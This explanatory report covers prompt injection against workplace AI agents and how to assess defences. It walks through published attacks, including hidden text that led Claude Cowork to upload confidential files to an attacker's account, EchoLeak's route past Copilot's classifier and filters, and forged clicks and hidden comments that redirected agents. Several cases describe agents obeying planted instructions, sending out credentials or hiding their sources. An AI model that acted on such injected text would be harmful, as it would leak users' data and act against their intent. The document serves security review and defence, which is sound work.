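# Prompt injection in AI coworkers: how to judge the defences when attackers adapt

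## AI coworkers and how prompt injection works

An AI coworker is a software agent that carries out multi-step office tasks using a person's or company's files, accounts and applications. A large language model chooses the steps, and ordinary software performs them. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a third party makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the code. An AI coworker reads a lot of text written by strangers and acts with its user's permissions, so a stranger whose text it reads has some chance of using those permissions.

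### The products in late 2026

Anthropic's AI coworker is Claude Cowork, which is now more a set of abilities than a separate application. The company merged Cowork with its ordinary chat on 16 September 2026, starting with individual subscribers, according to Vonk's *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026). Large customers followed in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). A conversation starts as chat. When a task needs files or code, Claude moves to a cloud environment that Anthropic runs, where it keeps working even after the user closes the laptop. Users choose Auto or Manual permissions for each conversation, and Manual is the default.

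The merger matters to anyone who reads older security advice. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, described Cowork in July as a local agent running on the employee's own machine, so some of the risks on that list belong to an arrangement that has since changed. (Borah works for Akto, a company that sells security for AI agents.)

Microsoft's product has a confusingly similar name, Copilot Cowork. It became generally available in June, according to Moore's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (2026). It sends Outlook mail, posts in Teams, manages the calendar and reorganises files, and the user approves each action before it happens, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026). It can also run a task on a schedule or whenever an email arrives, so somebody outside the company can trigger it. In *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026*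 (2026), Microsoft advertises uses that include pulling forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board and checking a stack of agreements against a legal team's playbook.

Copilot Cowork has also been able to use websites since August. Nopanen tested the feature in *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026) and found that, once an administrator has switched it on, it works in a hidden tab of the user's own browser, with the user's sign-ins. *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a separate browser in Anthropic's desktop app that does not use the user's tabs or logins.

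OpenAI has two products of this kind. ChatGPT Work launched in July with plugins for Slack, Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint (Revell, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison spent some weeks working out what it does, and found that the cloud version can run code with internet access, control a full Chrome browser, keep files between sessions and run prompts on a schedule (*Understanding ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

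In September OpenAI added always-on agents called dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Dots have been on by default for Enterprise customers since 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

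OpenClaw is the open-source alternative, which people run on their own infrastructure and talk to through WhatsApp, Slack, Teams and similar channels (Foroudian, *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*). Rudolph (2026) gives an example of its use in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. Your brother messages to ask which iPad you bought for your dad, you tell the agent to find out and reply, and it searches your email for the receipt and sends him the answer. Even this simple task involves reading an inbox of email that other people wrote and sending a message.

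### The loop

The model inside an AI coworker takes in text (and often images) and writes text. The software around the model, called the harness, handles everything else and supplies the model's context, memory, tools and permissions. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the coworker to list this month's supplier invoices, with amounts and due dates, and mail the list to the finance manager.

1. The harness puts the clerk's request into the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. The developer's standing instructions already sit there, along with descriptions of the available tools and sometimes notes from earlier sessions.
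2. The model reads the context and, instead of an answer, writes a tool call. This is a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs, for instance a search of the mailbox for attachments from suppliers.
3. The harness picks up the call, checks it against the permissions (or stops to ask the clerk) and runs the search through the clerk's account.
4. The harness appends the result to the context. Here that means the text of eleven invoices.
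5. The model reads the context again, now eleven invoices longer, and writes its next call, perhaps one that creates a spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no further call.

The context carries the task from one turn of the loop to the next. A line that came in with an invoice at step 4 is therefore still there several calls later, when the model decides whom to email, unless the harness has trimmed it. The model can only request an action, such as sending that email, and the harness performs or refuses it. A firm can therefore limit what a hijacked agent does even if nobody can guarantee how the model will behave.

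### Connectors, MCP and skills

A connector links the agent to an outside service such as a mailbox, a shared drive or Slack. The user signs in once, and from then on the service accepts the agent's calls as the user's own. Borah points out that the agent can then do whatever the user could do in that service, and that if this includes writing Slack messages under the user's name, an attacker has an easy way to move data out. An agent that needs only one folder for a task may have access to the whole drive.

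Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new link for every pairing of agent and service. On the service's side, an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the inputs. The harness copies those descriptions into the context. The model then picks a tool and writes a call, which the harness passes to the server. The server returns a result, which also goes into the context. A connector therefore lets outside text into the context as well as letting the agent act on the world, and whoever runs the server writes some of that text, both before and after the call.

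Skills are files of written instructions for a type of task, such as formatting a company's board memos, sometimes with scripts alongside. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork has built-in skills for Word, Excel, email, scheduling and more, and that users can add up to fifty of their own, which the product finds automatically at the start of each session. Anthropic's plugins combine skills, connectors and specialised sub-agents in a single install, according to the product page *Claude Cowork*. OpenClaw also supports skills and an MCP feature (release notes for *v2026.10.1*, 2026).

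A skill from an untrustworthy author is a worse problem than a hostile email. People install skills for the model to follow, so the skill's author doesn't have to trick the model into obeying, as the email's sender does.

### One stream of text

Suppose a supplier has planted a line of white text on a white background in one of the eleven invoices. The line asks any AI assistant that processes the document to place this supplier first in the list and describe it as preferred. The clerk sees a normal invoice. The harness extracts the file's text regardless of colour, so at step 4 the request enters the context with the amounts and due dates.

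The outcome of step 5 depends on how the model reads its context, which it takes in as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models compute with). Special marker tokens separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results, and training teaches the model to give these parts different weight. But the same computation runs over all the tokens, and nothing in it prevents a sentence in a tool result from steering the output just as a sentence from the clerk would. The markers are only evidence of who wrote what, so the model has to infer which text has authority, and it can get this wrong.

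Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. The language models in these products have no equivalent way to separate commands from data.

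A developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because genuine invoices contain instructions too, such as to pay by the thirtieth, quote a reference number and send queries to a certain address. The clerk wants some of these in the list. If the clerk had written "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", the model would even have had the user's authority to follow some of the instructions in the invoices. Whether the model should treat text as data or as instructions therefore depends on what the clerk intended, and the model receives those intentions only as more text in the same stream.

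If the model gets this example wrong, the finance manager receives a slightly odd list, which does little harm. But a supplier has steered the clerk's agent without the clerk's knowledge, and a harmful request could work the same way.

A dishonest invoice can fool a human bookkeeper as well as an AI coworker. But if anyone can subscribe to or download the AI coworker, an attacker can often practise on a copy of it in private, which isn't possible with a human bookkeeper.

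### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, and the victim is usually the application's developer. In early examples, people typed text that overrode an application's original purpose or made it reveal its developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, and the victim is the user or the user's employer. The invoice is an example of indirect injection, the kind that matters most for AI coworkers.

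Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. The assistant was a guess about future products, and it now looks like a small version of the ones on sale. They also attacked two real products, Bing Chat (Microsoft's search chatbot) and GitHub Copilot (which completes programmers' code).

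Several of their demonstrations apply directly to office agents. The mock assistant read a hostile email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. In another test, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, the attacker regained control as soon as the user asked the assistant to look up the last conversation. In a test on Bing Chat, the attackers instructed the chatbot to extract the user's real name without arousing suspicion. They didn't specify how, and the chatbot led up to the question with small talk about the user's job. Once an injection succeeded, its effect usually lasted for the rest of the session.

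These are demonstrations rather than measurements of how often the attacks succeed. Greshake and colleagues fed the mock assistant prepared content and reported no success rates, and their injections into GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. The models are also long obsolete. Their diagnosis that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled" still holds, as does their list of ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for an agent to retrieve, send it by email, or get users to paste it in.

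Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. An injection gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions as if they had the user's authority, and the action requested may be entirely ordinary. AI coworkers routinely send files to outside addresses, for example, and doing so in an attack is wrong only because the attacker, not the user, wants it done. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may therefore do badly against injection, because the injected request need not contain anything dangerous.

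Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap, since an attacker may plant a jailbreak in a document. In early 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain jailbreak prompts, but Greshake and colleagues found that such prompts worked when they arrived through a web page.

### The lethal trifecta

How much damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can do. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The clerk's agent has all three, because it can search the mailbox, read invoices from strangers and send email. If the supplier's request had instead been for last year's bank statements, a model that complied would have carried out the theft by itself, using the clerk's credentials.

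This attack fails if any one element is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak. An agent that reads only what its user wrote won't see the attacker's text, unless the user pasted it in. If the agent cannot send data out, a successful injection can make it gather the bank statements but not deliver them to the attacker, a step known in security as exfiltration.

The rule is good for quick triage because it doesn't require judging how clever the model is. It is harder to apply than it sounds, mostly because it is easy to miss ways that data can get out. An agent that cannot send email but can open web pages may still leak data, since a request to a website carries information to the site's owner. Code that runs with internet access can also send data out. In ChatGPT Work, a user can restrict that access to an allowlist of permitted destinations, but Willison found that the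 default appeared to allow all destinations. The equivalent in Claude had a very short allowlist.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete a folder, change an account number in a payment file or give its user a false summary of a contract.

An ordinary chatbot with no tools has little of this exposure. An injection there leaks a conversation, as Borah puts it, while the same injection in Cowork can take files, run commands, send messages as the user and schedule itself to run again. Within two days of Cowork's launch, researchers showed how files could be taken, using a document with hidden text that told Cowork to upload financial files to an attacker's account. Buyers can't easily avoid this risk because a useful assistant tends to have all three parts of the trifecta, and Rudolph's errand with the iPad receipt needs all of them.

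### Defences and the terms for testing them

Developers have three kinds of defence. They can train or prompt the model to ignore planted requests, usually by teaching it an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that puts the developer and the user above files, web pages and tool results. They can add detectors, which are separate classifiers that label content or actions as safe or hostile. Or they can use the software around the model to enforce limits that apply regardless of what the model writes.

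In the clerk's case, training succeeds if the model reads the hidden line and carries on with the list. A detector succeeds if it flags the invoice before the model reads it, or flags the suspicious email before the harness sends it. A software limit might allow the mail tool to write only to addresses inside the company. This limit would stop the bank statements from leaving by email even if the model follows the hidden instruction. However, it would not prevent the flattering entry in the list, and it would also stop the clerk from answering a supplier.

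Claims about how well attacks and defences work are usually stated as an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The same results can give very different rates depending on which unit is used. If an attacker tries ten payloads (injected texts) in each of ten scenarios and succeeds with one in each scenario, the rate is 10% of attacks but 100% of scenarios.

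Whether the attacker adapts matters just as much. A static test uses a fixed set of payloads written beforehand, while an adaptive attacker changes the payload in response to the defence. If a detector catches all fifty hostile invoices in a static test, that result covers only those fifty. A hostile supplier whose next invoice is blocked will presumably reword it and send it again.

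## Mapping what an agent reads, can reach and can send out

A security review of an AI coworker can start before anyone tests the model, with a three-column inventory. The first column lists every source an outsider can write to, the second every asset and permission the agent holds, and the third every channel by which data can leave. The inventory applies the lethal trifecta to one installation, item by item. Most of its value comes from listing each item, because a reviewer who only asks whether the agent "can send data out" will probably think of email and overlook other channels.

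### Filling in the columns

The first column depends on who writes the text, not who owns the system that delivers it. Strangers write much of the mail in a company's own mailbox, for example. In *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's engineers likewise point out that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a project description that an attacker wrote. They also warn that whoever runs a remote tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it.

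Even the user's own request can belong in this column. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. When the team posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, which meant they could encounter the prompt there.

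The second column should record everything the agent can reach, whether or not the task needs it. The third should include features that people don't usually think of as ways to send things out.

One feature often belongs in several columns, so it helps to go through the product feature by feature, as the table does for Claude Cowork. Most of the entries come from Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, and the rest are based on what such features usually do.

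| Feature | Text from outsiders | Assets and permissions | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected folders | Documents that other people sent or shared | Reading, editing and (after a prompt) deleting files | Any folder that syncs to people outside |
| Mail connector | Every incoming message | The mailbox, and sending under the user's name | Outgoing mail |
| Claude in Chrome | Web pages | Pages behind the user's logins | Forms, posts and web requests |
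| Code environment | Files and software packages it downloads | Copies of whatever files the task uses | Every permitted domain |
| Plugins and local MCP servers | Skills, tool descriptions and tool results | For local servers, the same rights as any program the user runs | Wherever the server connects |
| Computer use | Anything on the screen | Approved apps, including files outside the connected folders | Any approved app that can send |

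Restricting the code environment to a few domains covers only part of the last column. Anthropic notes that these network settings don't apply to web search, web fetch, MCP connections or Claude in Chrome. Web fetch is separately limited to search results and addresses the user has shared. The other channels need separate entries and controls.

### Joining the columns into attack paths

Everything the agent reads goes into one context. In principle, text from any source in the first column can therefore lead the agent to access any asset in the second and send data out through any channel in the third, if all three are available in the same session.

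Suppose the accounts clerk's agent reads incoming mail, attached invoices and suppliers' websites. It can reach the mailbox and a finance folder, and it can send mail or make web requests. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible paths. A perfect scanner for invoices would remove four of them, and blocking web requests would remove six. In general, removing one entry from a column of *n* entries removes 1/*n* of the paths, so removing an entry from the shortest column has the largest effect. The first column, what the agent reads, is rarely the shortest, because a useful office agent reads text from many strangers.

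The count weights all paths equally, though some are worse than others. For each path that matters, the reviewer can fill in this sentence: "Someone who can write to [this source] can get [this asset] out through [this channel], unless [this control] stops it." The reviewer can then judge the control. If it depends only on the model refusing or a classifier detecting the attack, the path is open some of the time. Anthropic's engineers write that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective". If the control is a limit in the software, the reviewer can check whether it covers this exact path.

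Attacks that don't steal data, such as those that delete files, need only what the first two columns list. Anthropic's help page likewise gives two conditions for a successful injection: Claude can read information from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could compromise the user.

Other paths run across several sessions. Anthropic's engineers warn that an injection that gets into the agent's memory, a working folder or the saved state of a scheduled task loads again each time the agent starts. The agent might read the hostile text on Monday, in a session that can't send anything out, and act on it on Thursday, in one that can. A reviewer who maps only single sessions would miss this, so the first column should also include anything the agent can write to and later reread.

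### Claude Cowork in January 2026

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Two days later the AI security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The demonstration is a good exercise in connecting what an agent reads with what it can reach and send out.

In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a document found online and described as a skill for real-estate work. It contains instructions in text too small and pale for a person to see. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude reads the document, follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account.

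The uploaded document goes in the first column. PromptArmor used a fake skill because people share skills, but stresses that the attack doesn't depend on one. An ordinary document, a web page or text from an MCP server would also work.

The second column, what the agent could reach, was short. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's Mac. The virtual machine could access only Claude's own settings folder and the folder the user had chosen, and the user's credentials never entered it. A hijacked Claude therefore couldn't search the rest of the computer, but it could still reach the valuable files, which were in the folder the user had connected for the task.

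The third column looked nearly empty too. The virtual machine blocked traffic to almost every domain. One of the few exceptions was Anthropic's programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. The API also stores files, and the key sent with a request determines which customer's storage a file goes to. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. The network control checked the destination and let the upload through because the address was Anthropic's. Anthropic's engineers later wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data had still been exfiltrated.

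No step in the sequence required the user's approval. Anyone who could get a document to the user could have Claude send them files from the connected folder, and the only safeguard was that Claude might refuse.

PromptArmor gives no success rates, so its results don't show how often Claude would have refused. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. In another test, where a developer uploads a malicious integration guide, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, a larger model with a better reputation for resisting injection, to give up customer records through the same opening. Two successes aren't enough to estimate how likely an attack is, but they show that the path existed and that choosing the stronger model didn't close it, which is what a buyer needs to know for an inventory.

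### Rehberger's earlier report and the repair

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already described this opening in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic had recently given network access to Claude's code interpreter, the part of the chat product that writes and runs programs. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that the access was on by default for certain plans. Some journalists have placed this earlier flaw in Claude Code, which is a different product.

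The default setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which Rehberger found first on the list of approved domains. In his demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a malicious document. Claude then retrieves the user's latest conversation, saves it to a file and uploads the file through that API to the attacker's account.

The attack worked on the first try. After that Claude kept refusing, apparently because the payload looked suspicious, but this only delayed Rehberger until he rewrote the payload to look more innocent.

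Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. An hour later the company closed the report as out of scope, saying it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The classification mattered because it affected the remedy. If the fault is that the model was fooled, the remedy is more training, but Rehberger placed the fault in the default network settings, which an engineer can change. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. But the vulnerability was still there when Cowork launched eleven weeks later.

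*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that, after PromptArmor's publication, Anthropic said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, including how it interacts with the vulnerable API. By May, Anthropic had added a small program inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to its API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The program has to run inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from a hijacked Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

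Rehberger had proposed essentially this in October, when he suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's engineers describe the episode as a risk they missed, and credit an unnamed third party. Willison, in a post also titled *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), identifies it as the same file-upload route he had covered in January. Describing the risk as "missed" is generous, because an outside researcher had reported the weakness before the product existed.

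The version of Cowork that Anthropic described in May closes the specific route that PromptArmor used. The engineers describe the repair only for Cowork and do not mention the chat product's code interpreter, where Rehberger found the problem. Since 6 October, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers rather than in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The cloud environment may well make the same check on tokens, but Anthropic doesn't say so on the help page, so a buyer should ask.

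Since the repair, researchers have also found ways around the desktop version's isolation. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers one on Windows that Anthropic doesn't accept as a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the computer. In *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports another, on Macs, that Anthropic has partly mitigated.

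### Anthropic's safeguards and the user's share

In February, Anthropic listed two safeguards for Cowork on its help page. It trained Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and it ran classifiers over untrusted content to flag injections. The current page lists both and several more. Claude runs code in an isolated, temporary environment that cannot reach the user's home or company network. In the automatic approval mode, Claude reviews each action for safety before it runs. Cowork also asks the user before permanently deleting a file and before using each application on their computer.

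Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of these controls. It says that isolation doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted. The review of actions skips any connector tool the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A tool that sends messages may well not be marked that way. The protection against deletion doesn't cover computer use. Each of these exceptions belongs in the inventory because it leaves some paths unprotected. The company also says that the chance of an attack remains "non-zero".

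Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks. It advises them to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, out of Claude's reach, to extend internet access only to sites they trust, and to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

Willison (2026) objected to that last piece of advice on launch day, in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*. He thought Anthropic was being honest about the risk, but that it was unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for such things. PromptArmor agreed, and added that Anthropic was telling people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops.

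PromptArmor's own demonstration supports the objection. The user had asked Claude to read the folder, so there was nothing odd about Claude doing so. The upload appeared as a running command, and the user had to expand the block to see the details. The block contained a request to Anthropic, the company that makes the product. To object, the user would have had to realise that the key in the request belonged to somebody else, which many programmers would also miss.

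Anthropic's help page also tells users, as it did in February, that they shouldn't expect to check every command and should look for broader signs, such as Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned. That is more realistic, but it wouldn't have caught this attack, and nobody is watching a scheduled task that runs overnight. Reviewing the logs afterwards may not help much either. Anthropic's engineers note that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

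The same engineers more or less concede Willison's point when they explain Cowork's design. They argue that office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands, and that where the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on. A reviewer can therefore leave out user vigilance when filling in what comes after "unless".

### Permitted domains and the attacker's account

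An allowlist of domains controls which addresses the agent's software can contact, but not whose account at those addresses receives the data. If a service on a permitted domain lets anyone open an account and store data, an attacker can open one too. Anthropic's engineers now describe an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function available through it.

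Few companies would think to distrust the vendor's own domain, and the other domains that companies commonly permit have the same weakness. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) goes through several of them:

- Programmers permit npm, a public library of software packages, so that the agent can install what it needs. Anyone with a free account can also publish a package there, so a hijacked agent could publish private data in one.
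- GitHub lets anyone publish files. It can therefore receive stolen data, and it can also supply the agent with further hostile instructions.
- Google's document domain also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker can own a form.
- A wildcard entry for a cloud provider, which permits every address ending in the provider's name, also permits the addresses that the provider rents to attackers.

Entries in the third column need more than a domain name. The reviewer also needs to know whether the service accepts uploads or submissions, and whether the agent could use it with credentials that came from outside the company. If both are true, data can leave through that domain. A company can respond by leaving the domain off the list, by naming one exact address instead of a wildcard, or by checking the account as well as the destination, as Anthropic's fix does. Checking the account is the most precise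 option, but it was easier for Anthropic because it issues the session tokens and can easily recognise the right one. A customer who wants the same check for GitHub or Google has to find or build a control that can tell the company's account from a stranger's.

Recording what the agent does is also a useful check on the list. In *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna had Claude Code use its various network tools in one session, recorded all the connections, and sorted them by destination, content and whether the request came from the user's machine or went through Anthropic. Such a record can reveal channels that the documentation leaves out, but it covers only the features used during the test.

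The software that enforces the list can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a bug in Claude Code's sandbox, fixed in November 2025, that caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. The settings page would have looked safe. A reviewer can catch this kind of fault by having the agent's environment request a harmless page that is not on the list and checking whether the request fails.

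## What researchers found in other workplace agents

Microsoft's and OpenAI's products and Anthropic's own browser extension have had flaws similar to the file-upload flaw in Cowork. Researchers published four of them between June 2025 and July 2026. In each case, the attack got past a defence the vendor already had in place.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office software. In early 2025 it did less than an AI coworker does now and couldn't send an email by itself. But to answer a question, it searched the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats and put whatever seemed relevant into the model's context, according to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Ravia's team at the security start-up Aim Security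 found the EchoLeak flaw.

In EchoLeak, the hostile text arrived in an email that anyone could send. Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked a question to which it seemed relevant. An attacker can't know that question in advance, so the team wrote one long email that touched on many common office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. EchoLeak counts as a "zero-click" attack because the user never had to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question, as they would in normal use.

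Four safeguards stood between that email and the company's data:

- A classifier scanned incoming text for injections. The team addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, since links can leak data. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one, which also works for images. Browsers load images automatically, so an image removes the need for a click.
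- A browser rule, called a content security policy, blocked images from any site that wasn't on Microsoft's list. But the list included a Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and this service passed the data on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

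The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the documents it had retrieved for the question. The context didn't include everything the user could open, but the attacker used the email to ask for the most sensitive item available. Ravia's team knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all to fix the flaw, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought this was very slow, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to SC Media,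 Microsoft also said that no attacker had exploited the flaw.

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It was new mainly because it needed no click and got past a classifier running in a major product.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case and matched eight possible defences to the steps of the attack in a table of ticks and crosses. They write that the ticks show full coverage "in our tests", but also that they ran no experiments and worked only from public accounts, so the ticks should be read as predictions. One of their suggestions follows directly from how the attack worked. If Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, this email would have had no effect, but Copilot would also sometimes ignore a message the user needed.

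### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

By 2026, such reports were appearing regularly. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which works in the browser where the user is already signed in to other accounts.

The extension includes nine ready-made tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments, according to The Hacker News (2026).

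In May, Anthropic restricted outside callers to the fixed list of nine tasks as a defence against a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. According to CyberScoop, the browser security firm LayerX had disclosed in the spring that the flaw let any other browser extension, even one without special permissions, feed hidden instructions to Claude. In the default mode, the user also has to click an approval box before Claude reads anything.

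Manifold Security, another security firm, then found that other extensions could still make any request the list allowed. Claude for Chrome starts a task when it registers a click on a button on Anthropic's website. The browser records whether a person or a script made the click, but Claude for Chrome doesn't check that record. Another extension that can run scripts on the website can therefore forge the click.

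With this flaw, the attacker can only choose among Anthropic's own prompts, so no hostile text enters the model. Manifold still classes it as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term.

Manifold demonstrated that a forged click starts the task. The approval box still appears in the default mode, but if the user has switched on "Act without asking", Claude reads the mail without stopping for approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. The Hacker News describes no demonstration in which the mail then reached the attacker. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) lists further consequences, such as Claude sending emails under the user's login, but these go beyond the published demonstration.

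Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying fault under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked its internal ticket for that fix resolved before 9 June. But The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had reported, and confirmed that it contained the same code. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July, although Manifold says the repair takes one line. A company that uses the extension should ask Anthropic which version fixed the flaw, and keep "Act without asking" off until it gets an answer.

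Manifold also found that the extension's side panel can open with every permission check switched off. Only the extension itself can currently trigger this, and Anthropic closed that report as informative. Manifold worries that a future bug could let an outsider trigger it too.

### An agent built by a link in ChatGPT

Employees create ChatGPT's workspace agents by telling a builder tool in ordinary language what they want. The agents can connect to and act in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams, and they can run on a schedule. In June 2026 Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found a flaw it called AgentForger, which let an attacker have an agent built inside somebody else's account.

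The instructions arrived in a link to ChatGPT's own website. The builder's page accepted a prompt in its web address and submitted it as soon as the page loaded, as if the signed-in user had typed it. The victim had to click the link, have access to workspace agents and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook.

If the prompt told it to, the builder could make all the decisions a user normally makes when creating an agent, including which tools to connect and whether to publish it. It could also change the approval setting for actions such as sending mail from the default "Always ask" to "Never ask". No new consent screen appeared because the victim had already authorised the connections. Even the preview ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

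In Zenity's demonstration, the new agent ran every five minutes, checked the victim's Outlook for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. It kept doing this after the victim closed the page. In a follow-up, Zenity used the agent to search for sensitive data, collect credentials and send phishing messages to colleagues in the victim's name.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. OpenAI removed the feature that let a link carry a prompt into the builder, and it detected no abuse, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. This stops attackers from using a link to insert a prompt, but it doesn't by itself address the second cause Zenity named, that ordinary-language instructions could change security settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists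 administrator controls over write actions. A buyer should find out whether an administrator can use them to lock the approval setting so that the builder can't change it.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing, reviewing and releasing code. A developer can connect an AI coding assistant to it through Microsoft's MCP server, and the assistant then works with that developer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

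On 21 July 2026 Manifold Security published an attack that starts with a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for a colleague's review. The attacker hides a comment in the pull request's description. The reviewer's browser doesn't display the comment, but an AI assistant helping with the review receives it with the rest of the text.

According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by the security vendor Secure.com, Microsoft had built a guardrail for this situation but had missed one tool. The consequences depend on the reviewer's access. According to ThreatCluster's *Azure DevOps MCP Server Vulnerability Enables AI Agent Hijacking* (2026), the assistant could open confidential wiki pages, start automated builds and releases in restricted projects, and send data out. The person who wrote the pull request needed no access to those projects.

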